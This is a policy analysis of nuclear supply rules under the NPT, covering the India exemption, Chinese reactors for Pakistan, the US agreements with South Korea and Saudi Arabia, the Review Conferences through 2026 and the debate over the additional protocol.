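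Arka Biswas offers a more ambitious defence in *India's NSG Membership* (2015), written for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. He argues that suppliers should judge a country by its behaviour, not by whether it has joined the NPT. Iraq, Iran and North Korea all joined, and he says that all three ran clandestine programmes or left to build weapons. India stayed out and, in his view, has an "impeccable" record. Canada could dispute that description, since its reactor produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Biswas is right that membership predicts behaviour imperfectly. But if suppliers judge by behaviour, a treaty member with decades of clean inspections should do at least as well as India, and the NSG's rules still require such a country to accept full-scope safeguards before it can buy a reactor.

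These are reasons to make some arrangement with India, but much weaker reasons to limit it to India. The suppliers could have offered the same terms to any country outside the treaty if it separated its civilian plants from its military ones, accepted inspection of the civilian plants and had a good export record. India might still have qualified, and treaty members would at least have known the rule.

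### Pakistan and the Chinese reactors

Pakistan, which also has nuclear weapons, asked for the same treatment as India from 2005, when the group began discussing India. During the negotiations China urged the group to act on the basis of "non-discrimination", which many members took to mean that Pakistan should get an exemption too. The phrase echoes Article IV, but the promise in that article applies only to members of the treaty, and Pakistan is not a member.

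The suppliers had a legitimate reason to treat Pakistan differently. From the mid-1980s until 2003, a black-market network based there sold nuclear technology to other countries, which export controls are meant to prevent. If the group had adopted general criteria in 2008, Pakistan could have failed them because of this record. Because the group had none, it never had to explain publicly why Pakistan did not qualify.

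China then supplied Pakistan without an exemption. Before joining the NSG in 2004, it had agreed to sell Pakistan two power reactors at Chashma. Suppliers may honour contracts that predate their obligations, and China told the group that it would keep fuelling those two. Biswas says China also assured the group that it would export no others, but Hibbs says only that it did not disclose plans for more. Pakistani officials said in 2006 that more were coming, and that China would wait to announce them until the American agreement with India went through.

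In 2010 China announced Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 and said an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States has formally contested this claim ever since. According to Hibbs, China never showed the Nuclear Suppliers Group that a commercial contract for the two reactors existed before China joined. China later set up more reactors at Chashma and Karachi, and by 2017 the group as a whole had stopped actively pursuing the matter.

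In the 1990s Russia claimed that a 1988 agreement allowed it to sell India power reactors despite the new safeguards rule. The United States asked for proof of a contract and didn't get it, but the sale went ahead. In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to the Indian reactors at Tarapur, citing the exception for the safety of existing plants. Nearly all the other members thought these exports broke the guidelines. Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004 and resumed it in 2006 under the same exception. Few objected then because the American agreement with India was already under discussion.

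Pakistan has reactors under IAEA safeguards, but China is its only willing seller, while India can look for suppliers across the whole group. However, China did not ask Pakistan to separate its civilian and military programmes, as India had agreed to do. A treaty member comparing the two cases might conclude that a powerful, patient supplier helps a buyer more than a good record does, and that the guidelines are strictest for buyers without such a supplier.

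### Two countries waiting to join

India can buy most of what it wants without belonging to the NSG. Membership would give it a vote on the rules and, because the group works by consensus, a veto over changes, including any attempt to cut India off. Membership would also help India sell its own nuclear equipment and add to its standing as a major power.

The United States announced its support for Indian membership in the group in 2010. In a "Food for Thought" paper the next year, it told the group that NPT membership was one of several factors to consider when admitting a country, rather than a requirement. This was a fair reading, since the group's published description of itself refers to factors, though every current member belongs to the treaty. Supporters of India's bid also point to France, which helped found the group but joined the NPT only in 1992. Hibbs explains that this precedent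 is weaker than it looks because France had tested before the 1967 cut-off and could join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state at any time, as the other suppliers expected it to, while India can join only by giving up its weapons.

India and Pakistan both applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. The Obama administration pressed hard for India and may have won over nearly all the reluctant governments, but not China. By 2015 China was linking India's membership to its own exclusion from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a separate supplier club. Later it said that India should first join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Many members took this as a sign that China wasn't serious about admitting Pakistan either, since Pakistan would fail the same test. Some participants and senior Indian diplomats attributed China's opposition to rivalry with India, since membership would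 strengthen India's claim to a permanent seat on the UN Security Council, which China opposed.

In 2016, Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group, got India to agree in principle that it would not block Pakistan later if India were admitted. This addressed the members' fear that whichever country entered first would lock out the other, but China still did not agree.

Neither country has been admitted. India was still collecting endorsements in 2026. During a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. The deadlock complicates the Non-Aligned complaint about procedure, because developing countries inside the NPT that want a say in the rules have watched the club spend years on two nuclear-armed states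 that refused to join the treaty.

### The line between the five and everyone else

Since the 1970s the NSG's guidelines have also not applied to sales to the five recognized nuclear powers, which can buy from one another without accepting full-scope safeguards or meeting the 2011 criteria. Russia, for example, built centrifuge enrichment plants in China.

The suppliers can defend treating the five nuclear-weapon states differently more easily than they can defend the Indian exemption, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes the same distinction. Checking whether a state is making nuclear weapons has little point if the treaty allows it to have them. Every non-nuclear-weapon state accepted the distinction when it joined, but many expected the five to disarm. The longer the five fail to do so, the more the distinction looks like a permanent privilege. National rules can also be stricter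 than the group's. For instance, the US Congress made nuclear exports to China depend on certification that China was meeting certain non-proliferation conditions.

India doesn't fit neatly into either category, nuclear-weapon state or non-nuclear-weapon state. In 2008 representatives of the members said that the exemption did not make India a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Hibbs points out that if India joined the group, the members would have to decide whether their rules for non-nuclear-weapon states still applied to it.

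### What different allies get from Washington

Among non-nuclear-weapon states inside the treaty, the largest differences in treatment come from national policy. The United States negotiates a "123 agreement" with a country, named after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, before American companies can sell it reactors or fuel. The United States keeps a right of consent over what the buyer later does with the material, and has used this right quite differently with different partners.

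| Partner | Enrichment and reprocessing under the US agreement | Additional protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Advance consent to reprocess used fuel | In force |
| South Korea | Needs US consent for either; a joint commission may approve enrichment below 20 per cent | In force |
| United Arab Emirates | Gives up both on its territory | In force |
| Saudi Arabia (pending) | Possible enrichment after a joint study | Not required |

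South Korea also sought advance consent when it negotiated its 2015 agreement, but did not get it (Kim 2026, *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*). South Korea and Japan are both treaty members, close American allies and advanced nuclear countries, so the NSG's criteria do little to distinguish them, and their histories do more. Japan was already developing its fuel cycle when the United States gave its consent in the 1980s. South Korea's scientists had carried out undeclared enrichment experiments, and in 1992 the two Koreas promised each other not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants. The United States could reasonably worry about releasing the South from that promise while asking the North to keep it, but North Korea broke the promise long ago.

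In November 2025 President Donald Trump dropped American opposition to South Korean enrichment. The two governments have since been negotiating over a programme, though without any transfer of American enrichment technology. They met in June 2026 and planned a second round of talks for July. By October the second round still had no date, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026), and South Korea still needed American consent. A US official told reporters in Seoul that there were opportunities to collaborate on both technologies but "a lot of issues" to work through, Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reported. At the end of October a senior presidential official in Seoul said the talks were still on hold, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US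 agreement into action* (2026).

South Korea has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in exchange for lower tariffs. Its first vice foreign minister told legislators that investment was "closely linked to security matters". But how much a country invests seems to have nothing to do with whether its enrichment plant would be peaceful.

### The Saudi agreement

The agreement that the United States signed with Saudi Arabia in July 2026 departs further from earlier practice. American negotiators dropped two demands they had pressed for over a decade, that Saudi Arabia accept an additional protocol and that it forgo enrichment. The text provides for a two-year joint study, after which the two governments could agree in writing to allow enrichment in the kingdom, up to 5 per cent at first and up to 20 per cent after another study. The United States might build the plant as a "black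 box", though it has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Saudi Arabia would accept a special safeguards agreement instead of a protocol. The IAEA would apply it at sites where the two countries cooperate, and inspectors could come at short notice. The main reason for having a protocol is to let inspectors visit undeclared sites elsewhere, but the Arms Control Association, which has read the text, finds no right to such visits.

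If the United States supplied an enrichment plant on these terms, it would probably breach the NSG's 2011 criteria. Saudi Arabia has refused a protocol. American lawyers might cite the clause that accepts other suitable safeguards agreements approved by the IAEA's board, but it applies only "pending" a protocol. The criteria also require effective export controls, and the American government says in its assessment of the deal that the kingdom "currently lacks comprehensive export control and dual-use regulations". The Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker?* (2026) points out that the United States led the campaign for these criteria.

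The day after the signing, Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognized Israel. The agreement's text contains no such condition, and Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that Saudi Arabia did not respond to Trump's demand. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported on 4 December that the agreement would take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it, which looked unlikely. Democrats take control of Congress in January and could still make the agreement difficult to carry out, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

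The United Arab Emirates has the clearest grievance, since it gave up enrichment in 2009 and accepted the Additional Protocol. Its agreement with the United States lets it ask for new terms if a neighbour gets better ones. Treaty members that have not accepted the protocol have no such clause, but they can ask why the United States, which calls the protocol essential, would consider waiving it for Saudi Arabia, whose crown prince has said the country would match an Iranian bomb.

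### Which inequality is hardest to defend

The Indian exemption is still the strongest evidence for the charge of double standards. The whole group adopted it in writing, and it exempted India, a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, from the condition that treaty members had accepted by joining. The suppliers can show that they got something in return, but they can't point to a rule that India met and others did not.

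The Saudi agreement may come to look worse, because enrichment technology is more dangerous than a power reactor and the United States would be breaking criteria it had promoted. But nobody has approved a transfer yet, and one government's decision is weaker evidence about the group than a consensus of its 45 members. Saudi Arabia is also a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Non-Aligned states have long said that such countries should be able to buy without an Additional Protocol, so they could object that other countries got less but hardly that Saudi Arabia got too much.

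The exemption for the five nuclear powers affects far more countries than either of these and has the most principled defence, because it comes from a treaty that the other countries chose to join.

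## What fifty years of Review Conferences did with the complaint

NPT members have held eleven Review Conferences since 1975, and the Non-Aligned states, which make up more than half of the membership, have used them to ask for easier access to nuclear technology. Over the same period, the suppliers added most of the conditions the movement objects to. The conferences did little to prevent this, partly because of how they make decisions and partly because the movement usually cared more about other issues.

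### From working paper to final document

A demand usually begins as a working paper, which a government or group submits to a Review Conference or a preparatory meeting. Three main committees then each discuss part of the treaty. Under the 2026 agenda, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, Main Committee II discussed Article III and Main Committee III discussed Article IV. This division is awkward for the Article IV complaint because delegates mostly discuss export controls in the second committee, alongside safeguards, and the right to technology in the third.

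Each committee's chair tries to write a text that everyone can accept. The conference president combines the results in a draft final document. The full conference adopts the draft if nobody objects, so a single government can block it.

This veto comes from practice, and the rules allow a vote. If all efforts at consensus fail, the president must wait 48 hours and try again. The conference can then decide by two thirds of those voting, provided that they are also a majority of the states taking part. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, nearly all of them in the treaty. If all 191 parties voted, a decision would need 128 votes, so the movement would need few allies.

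No Review Conference has adopted a final document by vote. A vote against the suppliers would show that most governments dislike their rules, which the suppliers already know, and they could keep applying those rules through their own export laws. Members of the movement might also worry about losing the next vote themselves. In 2026 the United States reportedly considered demanding a vote on Iran's election as a vice-president of the conference (Reaching Critical Will, *NPT News in Review*, 2026).

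The movement might ask the conference to call for an end to all export restrictions on treaty members with comprehensive safeguards. If a supplier objects, the chair can leave the sentence out, attribute it to "some States parties", or qualify it until the supplier accepts it. In Action 51 of the 2010 action plan, for example, the members agreed to eliminate "undue constraints inconsistent with the Treaty". A supplier that considers its own constraints neither undue nor inconsistent could accept this without changing them.

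The preparatory meetings often end without even this much agreement. In 2024 the chair consulted each regional group and revised his summary of the debate, according to a United Nations meeting record. He then issued it as his own working paper. The United Nations' *Chair's summary* (2024) opens with a warning that it "is not agreed language", and it sorts opinions by whether all, many, some or one of the parties held them.

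The Non-Aligned states have a veto too, but they can't use it to make the suppliers change their rules. The NSG's guidelines don't need the conference's approval and stay in force whether or not it adopts a final document, so blocking the document mainly hurts the states that wanted it to change something.

### The attempts to negotiate supply terms

The movement would prefer rules that buyers and sellers negotiate together. Governments tried to write such rules twice in the 1980s.

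Importers had good reason to want them, because even rich buyers had learned that a supplier could change its terms after signing a contract. In 1977 Canada stopped uranium deliveries to Western Europe and Japan until they accepted stricter conditions. The next year the US Congress passed a law that required the government to renegotiate its existing nuclear agreements and made comprehensive safeguards a condition for exports.

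In 1980 the IAEA's board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply, which was open to every member of the agency. It was supposed to find ways to make nuclear supplies more predictable that were consistent with non-proliferation. The delegates made progress on procedures for revising cooperation agreements and for helping a country whose supplies had been cut off. But they couldn't agree on the principles that should govern nuclear trade, and the committee stopped meeting in 1987.

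The other attempt was the UN Conference for the Promotion of International Cooperation in the Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy. The General Assembly called for it in 1977, but it did not convene until 1987. Delegates spent about three weeks in Geneva that March and April looking for principles of nuclear cooperation that every country could accept, and reported that they had not found any.

Both negotiations failed over the same question. Buyers wanted suppliers to promise not to change the terms on their own. Suppliers were willing to promise dependable supplies only to countries that met their non-proliferation conditions, and many wanted those conditions to include comprehensive safeguards. India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil, which were outside the NPT at the time, took part in the talks and rejected such safeguards.

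Developing countries inside the treaty had already accepted comprehensive safeguards, so they might have got a better deal by negotiating separately. Suppliers could have promised them dependable supplies and refused to sell to countries outside it, which is roughly what the Non-Aligned papers now ask for. But this would have split the developing countries, because some of those with the most advanced nuclear programmes had not joined the treaty.

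Countries were also under less pressure to agree by 1987. Orders for new reactors had fallen, the Chernobyl accident had happened the year before, and uranium was cheap and plentiful. A country that wanted ordinary reactor fuel could usually buy it without new international principles.

These failures weaken the case for open negotiations as a remedy. Both bodies included the buyers but sought consensus, so the suppliers could still block anything they disliked. Governments later found it easier to agree on a narrower kind of assurance. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan, fully operational since 2019, holds low-enriched uranium for eligible countries that cannot get fuel on the market. It protects them if their supply is interrupted, but does not help a country acquire an enrichment plant.

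### The export-control texts

The Zangger Committee's 2026 working paper, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, collects what the conferences have written about export controls. The record is useful, but the suppliers chose the extracts. For instance, they include three actions on export controls from the 2010 action plan but leave out Action 51, on undue constraints.

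| Conference | Main demand about exports | Text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Common safeguards on sales to countries outside the treaty | Final document notes the suppliers' minimum requirements | Members accept the Zangger Committee's work without naming it |
| 1980 | More dependable supplies | No final document | Talks continue at the IAEA |
| 1985 | An up-to-date trigger list | Final document says improvements should reflect advances in technology | The Zangger Committee keeps expanding its list |
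| 1990 | Comprehensive safeguards as a condition of supply; no obstacles to members' purchases | Agreement in Main Committee II only | The NSG adopts the safeguards condition in 1992 |
| 1995 | Comprehensive safeguards; more openness about controls | Decision 2 includes both | Suppliers offer seminars and dialogue but keep control of the rules |
| 2000 | Export rules that do not hamper members | Final document asks for this and for transparency | No outside body checks whether suppliers comply |
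| 2005 | No agreed position | No text | None |
| 2010 | Export controls that respect Article IV | Actions 35–37 on controls; Action 51 on undue constraints | The NSG adopts stricter enrichment criteria in 2011 |
| 2015 | Much the same as in 2010 | Committee chair's text, without agreement | None |
| 2022 | Full access for developing countries | Committee chair's text, without agreement | None |
| 2026 | Inclusive control regimes and no restrictions on peaceful exchanges | President's drafts, which he never put to a decision | None |

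Mohamed Shaker, the historian of the treaty's negotiation, presided over the 1985 conference. *NPT Review Conference 2026*, published by the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA, credits his practice of "agreeing to disagree" with helping the members adopt a final declaration. The practice let governments approve a document without settling every dispute in it, but it could not produce a common position on supply.

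In 1990, Main Committee II recommended that suppliers require non-nuclear-weapon states to accept "IAEA safeguards on all their current and future nuclear activities" as a condition of supply. The full conference never adopted this because a dispute over a nuclear test ban prevented a final declaration. The NSG nevertheless cites the committee's recommendation in explaining its 1992 decision.

The same committee also observed that items on the trigger list are essential for peaceful nuclear programmes, and asked the Zangger Committee to "continue to take appropriate measures" to ensure that its requirements did not hamper treaty members' purchases. The word "continue" implied that the Zangger Committee was already doing this, so the suppliers could treat the request as a description of their existing practice. By contrast, they turned the first passage, which had the same status, into a rule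 within two years.

Developing countries had more leverage at the 1995 conference than at any other. The treaty's original term was 25 years, and the members had to decide by majority how long to extend it. They extended it indefinitely and also adopted decisions on principles and on the review process, along with a resolution on the Middle East. Rauf (2026) writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* that the resolution was essential in persuading the Arab states to accept the extension.

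In Decision 2, the members agreed that new supply arrangements should require full-scope safeguards and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. They also agreed to promote transparency in export controls through "dialogue and cooperation among all interested States party to the Treaty". This promised buyers more information about the rules but gave them no formal part in making them. A working group had gone further, calling for wider participation in consultations on how to write and revise the guidelines, but it reached only informal consensus, and the IAEA published the text for information.

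In 2001 the Zangger Committee started an outreach programme that shows how the suppliers understood this promise. The committee meets other treaty members to explain its lists and conditions and to discuss common concerns. It describes itself as a technical body and specifies that the outreach "will not be a political dialogue". Governments can learn a good deal about the controls from these meetings, but they probably won't get them changed there.

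In 2000 the members adopted the clearest request to the suppliers in any final document. They asked for transparency in all supplier arrangements, which covered the NSG as well as the Zangger Committee, and asked suppliers to "continue to take appropriate measures" so that their guidelines did not hamper members' peaceful nuclear development. But the members kept the word "continue", implying that suppliers were already taking such measures, and set up no procedure for deciding whether a guideline hampered anyone.

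The suppliers did not get all they wanted either. In 1990 Main Committee II urged all states to adopt the Zangger Committee's requirements for sales to countries outside the treaty. The 1995 working group only invited states to consider applying them. A similar invitation in 2000 did not win final agreement, and no final document has mentioned the committee by name. Buyers could therefore withhold an explicit endorsement, even though they couldn't remove the controls.

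### The 2010 action plan

The 2010 conference was the last to adopt a substantive final document. Members agreed on the document's action plan by consensus but only noted its review section, which is the president's account of the debate.

In the review section, the president wrote that members needed national export rules that took account of Articles I, II and III while "fully respecting" Article IV. He also noted the view of "numerous States" that effective, transparent controls create confidence and so make the fullest possible exchange easier. Because he attributed this view to some governments, others could reject it.

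In Action 35, the members urged one another to make sure that their nuclear exports did not help anyone develop weapons, and to keep those exports in line with the treaty's purposes, "particularly, in articles I, II and III". The list omits Article IV, although it appears in Action 51.

Action 36 encourages members "to make use of multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines and understandings" when they write their own export controls. A supplier can read this as support for the NSG's guidelines, which 46 governments had agreed on by then. A Non-Aligned government can reply that a few dozen exporters are not the whole treaty membership, and that "multilaterally" should mean a negotiation open to all. The wording permits both readings, which probably made it easier to adopt. Because Action 36 only encourages states to use such guidelines, a government that ignores them does not break a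 promise.

Action 37 asks exporters to consider whether a buyer has "brought into force IAEA safeguards obligations". It doesn't mention the additional protocol, so a supplier can take the protocol into account without claiming that the conference required it. When the suppliers adopted their enrichment criteria a year later, they could cite Action 36 to justify having guidelines, but the action plan contained none of the conditions they added.

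The buyers also made gains in 2010, when the members agreed to give non-nuclear-weapon states preferential treatment in promoting peaceful uses and encouraged extra contributions to an initiative to raise $100 million over five years for the IAEA's work. These steps helped with the complaint about assistance, which suppliers could satisfy by paying for projects without changing an export rule.

### What ended the next three conferences

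The later conferences failed over other disputes. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the United States blocked consensus in 2015 over a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

Main Committee II had not agreed on its own text at either conference, so a settlement on the Middle East or Ukraine would not automatically have produced one on exports. The chair's 2022 text shows a possible bargain. It called on members to respect developing countries' "legitimate right" to "full access to nuclear material, equipment and technological information", and it repeated the 2010 language on undue constraints. It also took note of the NSG's dual-use guidelines and welcomed the growing number of governments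 that followed such rules. Each side would have gained language it could quote, but disagreements over other subjects prevented the text from being adopted.

The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. On the first morning the United States objected to the Non-Aligned Movement's nomination of Iran as one of 34 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. Australia, Britain, France, Germany and the United Arab Emirates supported the objection, although the Emirates belongs to the movement. The objectors dissociated themselves from Iran's election but did not block it.

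The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated his first draft unusually early so that delegates had more time to negotiate. He still struggled to get them to agree on a long text. In the final week he invited comments on the second revision in order, starting with the preamble. *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reports that the delegates had not finished the preamble after two full sessions.

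Viet then cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third, on 21 May, according to Elbahtimy's *One Day To Go* (2026). Around midnight he issued an eight-page final version. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) calls it CRP.2/Rev.4, though Rauf and others call it CRP.4.

One paragraph remained in brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. It called for compliance with safeguards and ended by emphasizing that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected the reference and complained that the conference president had removed earlier language about the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities.

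Viet announced that there was no consensus rather than put the draft to the conference and make a state object in public. As Elbahtimy (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, the objector would have been Iran or the United States, depending on the wording.

The American delegate said that Iran had held the conference hostage. Sethi and Samudra (2026) argue that the members failed collectively because of problems that had been growing for decades. Both accounts are partly true. The Iran paragraph was the immediate obstacle, but Viet said that other sections were also causing difficulties, and Elbahtimy describes widespread indifference to the weakened draft, even among the treaty's traditional supporters. None of these people attributes the failure to export controls.

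At the end of the conference, the United States proposed separately adopting the section on improving the review process, which wasn't in dispute. Japan agreed, but Russia and China opposed splitting the package, and the proposal failed. Even if the members had agreed on every word about nuclear supplies, a dispute about Iran could still have kept that text from being adopted.

### Article IV in the 2026 drafts

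An anonymous online comparison, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), quotes much of the first draft and its first revision. Nobody has verified it, so its details may be wrong, but its account of the early Iran and nuclear-sharing paragraphs fits the UN's description.

If the quotations are accurate, the movement made a small gain on the additional protocol. The first draft called concluding one "a sovereign decision of each State", and the first revision changed this to "a voluntary, sovereign decision", which was close to what the movement had asked for. But both drafts encouraged all members to conclude a protocol as soon as possible.

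The movement had less success arguing that comprehensive safeguards agreements alone give suppliers enough assurance to lift their restrictions. Both drafts stated that such agreements had given only "a limited level of assurance" about undeclared nuclear material and activities, language the members had also used in 2010. A supplier could quote it to explain why it wanted a protocol before selling an enrichment plant.

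On access, the first draft encouraged members to help developing countries with equipment and training. The revision added "transfer of nuclear technology" but did not specify which technology, so a hospital isotope programme could satisfy it. The movement had asked for much more than this, calling on the conference to reject any restrictions on peaceful exchanges.

It also wanted no new benchmarks for small modular reactors. But the draft standard for safety and security for new technologies rose from "a high level" to "the highest levels", the wording that Brazil opposed.

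The comparison describes the export-control paragraphs as largely unchanged between these two drafts but doesn't quote them. For the later drafts, the UN, Elbahtimy, Rauf, and Flatoff and Kimball list many deletions on subjects such as disarmament, North Korea, nuclear sharing and Ukraine. They don't list any concession by suppliers or any fight over the suppliers' guidelines. Most of these observers were mainly interested in disarmament, so they may have missed a smaller change. But they would probably have noticed if the movement had won its demand for inclusive control regimes or had threatened to block the document over it.

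Suppliers also had demands. Britain wanted the outcome document to reflect its reading of Article IV on enrichment, which it called "not a narrowing of Article 4", according to the United Nations transcript. The bracketed paragraph on Iran concerned safeguards and weapons and did not mention enrichment, so Iran's acceptance of it would not have settled the disagreement about Article IV.

### Resistance to the additional protocol

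The complaint has affected the status of the additional protocol more than the number of countries with one. At the end of 2024, roughly three quarters of the states with comprehensive safeguards also had a protocol in force, a high share for a voluntary agreement.

About a hundred states had a protocol in force by 2010, thirteen years after the IAEA approved the model, and about forty more followed over the next fourteen years. Adoption would probably have slowed even if the suppliers had not made the protocol a condition for enrichment sales in 2011, because the most willing governments would have joined first and many of the others had little nuclear activity and few officials to deal with the paperwork.

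Some of the best-known refusals also have other explanations. Egypt has long objected to accepting more inspections while Israel stays outside the treaty. Brazil said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would not accept further NPT obligations until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Like the Article IV complaint, these objections concern unequal obligations, but better terms for buying nuclear equipment would not resolve them.

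The resistance helped keep the protocol from becoming a general requirement. In 2010 the treaty's members agreed that accepting it was each state's sovereign decision. President George W. Bush had proposed in 2004 that only countries that had signed a protocol be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes, but the NSG never adopted this. Brazil, which had no protocol, opposed making it a condition of supply, and the NSG's narrower 2011 criteria left room for the regional alternative.

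This is probably the complaint's clearest success, and it depended heavily on governments with a veto inside the club. A developing country that wants a reactor but not a protocol has benefited from Brazil's seat in the NSG at least as much as from the movement's papers. Such a country has less protection against individual suppliers, which can still ask for a protocol under their own laws.

Iran has shown why suppliers are uneasy about leaving the protocol voluntary. It signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it until 2006 without ratifying it, then applied it again from 2016 under the nuclear deal. In February 2021, after the United States had left the deal and restored sanctions, Iran stopped applying it. Inspectors lost much of their additional access during a dispute about Iran's nuclear activities, and the treaty did not oblige Iran to restore that access.

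### Leaving the treaty

No state has left the NPT over Article IV. Article X lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardized its "supreme interests". Because each member makes this decision for itself, a government could claim that being refused an enrichment plant meets the test, but it would have to explain the claim to the other members and the Security Council.

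North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal. It did so in 1993 during a dispute over inspections, suspended the decision, and revived it in January 2003, citing American hostility and pressure from the IAEA. The members have never formally settled its status. Its case shows how weak the withdrawal clause is, but it offers little evidence about how frustrated buyers behave.

Leaving the treaty would usually make it harder for a government to import more nuclear technology. Suppliers would doubt its intentions, and it would lose its claim under Article IV. It could keep trading under the NSG's rules only if it kept comprehensive safeguards in force. The Non-Aligned states themselves want a ban on transfers to countries outside the treaty. India eventually got an exemption, but it needed support from the United States and consent from every other supplier.

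Iran's reasons for considering withdrawal are different, because it already has enrichment technology and mainly wants to keep it. American and Israeli forces attacked its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran's government said legislators were preparing a bill to leave the treaty. More attacks followed in February, March and April 2026. Iran still came to the Review Conference as a member, and claimed the right to enrich uranium and the protection it thought a safeguarded programme deserved.

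It argued that two nuclear-armed states had attacked a non-nuclear-weapon state's inspected facilities and were now using the conference to distort the facts. Reaching Critical Will, which is strongly critical of the United States, adds that the IAEA had found no credible signs of weapons-related work in Iran after 2009. The attack is a serious problem for the treaty's bargain because governments accept inspection partly to show their facilities are peaceful, and they may see less point in it if inspected facilities can still be bombed.

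The United States replied that Iran had refused inspectors access and information and had enriched uranium to levels with "no civilian purpose". The IAEA's board had found in June 2025 that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Attacking a facility does not resolve questions about undeclared material elsewhere, and Iran's right under Article IV depends on keeping its programme peaceful.

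The sentence that Iran rejected in May 2026 would have added little to its existing duties, because Article II already bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons while it remains a member. But the sentence singled Iran out, and the word "never" could suggest that the ban would continue even if Iran left. Accepting that would have meant giving up one of the few threats Iran could still make, just after it had kept its membership through a second round of attacks.

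## The suppliers' defence and the evidence on blocked trade

In fifty years of Review Conferences, states never established how much peaceful trade the suppliers' conditions had stopped. The Non-Aligned states do not identify any refused sale in their papers, and the suppliers do not publish how many sales they have refused. The suppliers still claim that their rules make nuclear trade easier. There is some evidence, but most of it measures something slightly different from what the two sides dispute.

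### Why suppliers say that controls help trade

In its official description of itself, which the IAEA reissued in May 2026, the NSG says that for its members "cooperation is the principle and restrictions are the exception". The group argues from the position of an exporting government, whose ministers may have to defend a reactor sale to parliament, allies and the buyer's neighbours. If the buyer has given the assurances that 48 governments ask for, they have what the group calls "legitimate and defensible arguments" that the risk is low. Standard conditions can also speed up a sale, because officials don't have to work out new safeguards terms each time.

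The Vienna Group of Ten, another group of suppliers, makes this case at NPT meetings. Despite its name, it has eleven members, including Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden. Its paper *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024) calls effective export controls "central to enabling cooperation" in peaceful uses.

Canada's own history gives this some support. After India's test, Canada cut off uranium for a time even to Western Europe and Japan. A supplier that loses confidence can evidently badly damage trade, and common rules might prevent that. But the argument is stronger for some conditions than for others. Safeguards on a reactor probably do make exporters more willing to sell reactors, but it is harder to believe that the 2011 criteria have made anyone more willing to sell enrichment plants, since they have not led to any known sale to a newcomer.

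Suppliers also argue that without a policy against undercutting one another, careful states would lose contracts to careless ones and face pressure from their own companies to relax controls. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) calls the exchange of denial notices a "no undercut policy", although members that receive a notice for dual-use goods may still approve the sale after consulting. Concern about competition also lay behind the Zangger Committee's first list.

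A buyer might reply that sellers who agree not to compete on terms are behaving like a cartel. The NSG answers that it has no mechanism for limiting supply, and that most of its members lack a self-sufficient fuel cycle, import a lot of nuclear goods, and have to give the same assurances as anyone else. This is a good reply, because a cartel of sellers doesn't usually consist mostly of customers. But Finland, which imports reactors and fuel, can veto a new condition before it has to meet it, and Kenya has no such veto because it isn't a member.

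The suppliers also say that their technical work benefits everyone. To control exports as the Security Council requires, a government has to know which valves, pumps and machine tools matter and at what specifications, and keep up as the technology changes. The NSG does this work for its members and publishes the result. A review that ended in 2013 produced 54 amendments, and a standing group of technical experts now advises on updates. Maletta and colleagues doubt that small export-control offices could do the work alone, and they expect that a United Nations body working by consensus would be slower. By 2015, fifteen countries briefed by the NSG had fully aligned their export controls with its guidelines and lists.

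This is probably the easiest of the suppliers' arguments to accept, but it defends only the lists. A government can adopt the list of valves and still object to the conditions other countries set for selling it those valves.

The Vienna Group's paper reassures states that controls "enable" cooperation, but it also urges all states to require an additional protocol for every new supply arrangement, which would cover reactors and fuel as well as enrichment plants. Many of the states without a protocol have little nuclear activity and might not notice. The others would be refused new supplies until they signed something the treaty does not require.

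### Counting refusals

The NSG says that "few NPT parties have been refused" items on its lists, and that almost all refusals concerned "States with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes". It said the same in the 2022 edition of the document, and neither edition gives a number, a period or country names. According to Maletta and colleagues, the group does not collect or publish data on approvals and denials. Its members do notify each other when they refuse dual-use exports, so they could presumably publish a yearly total without embarrassing any company.

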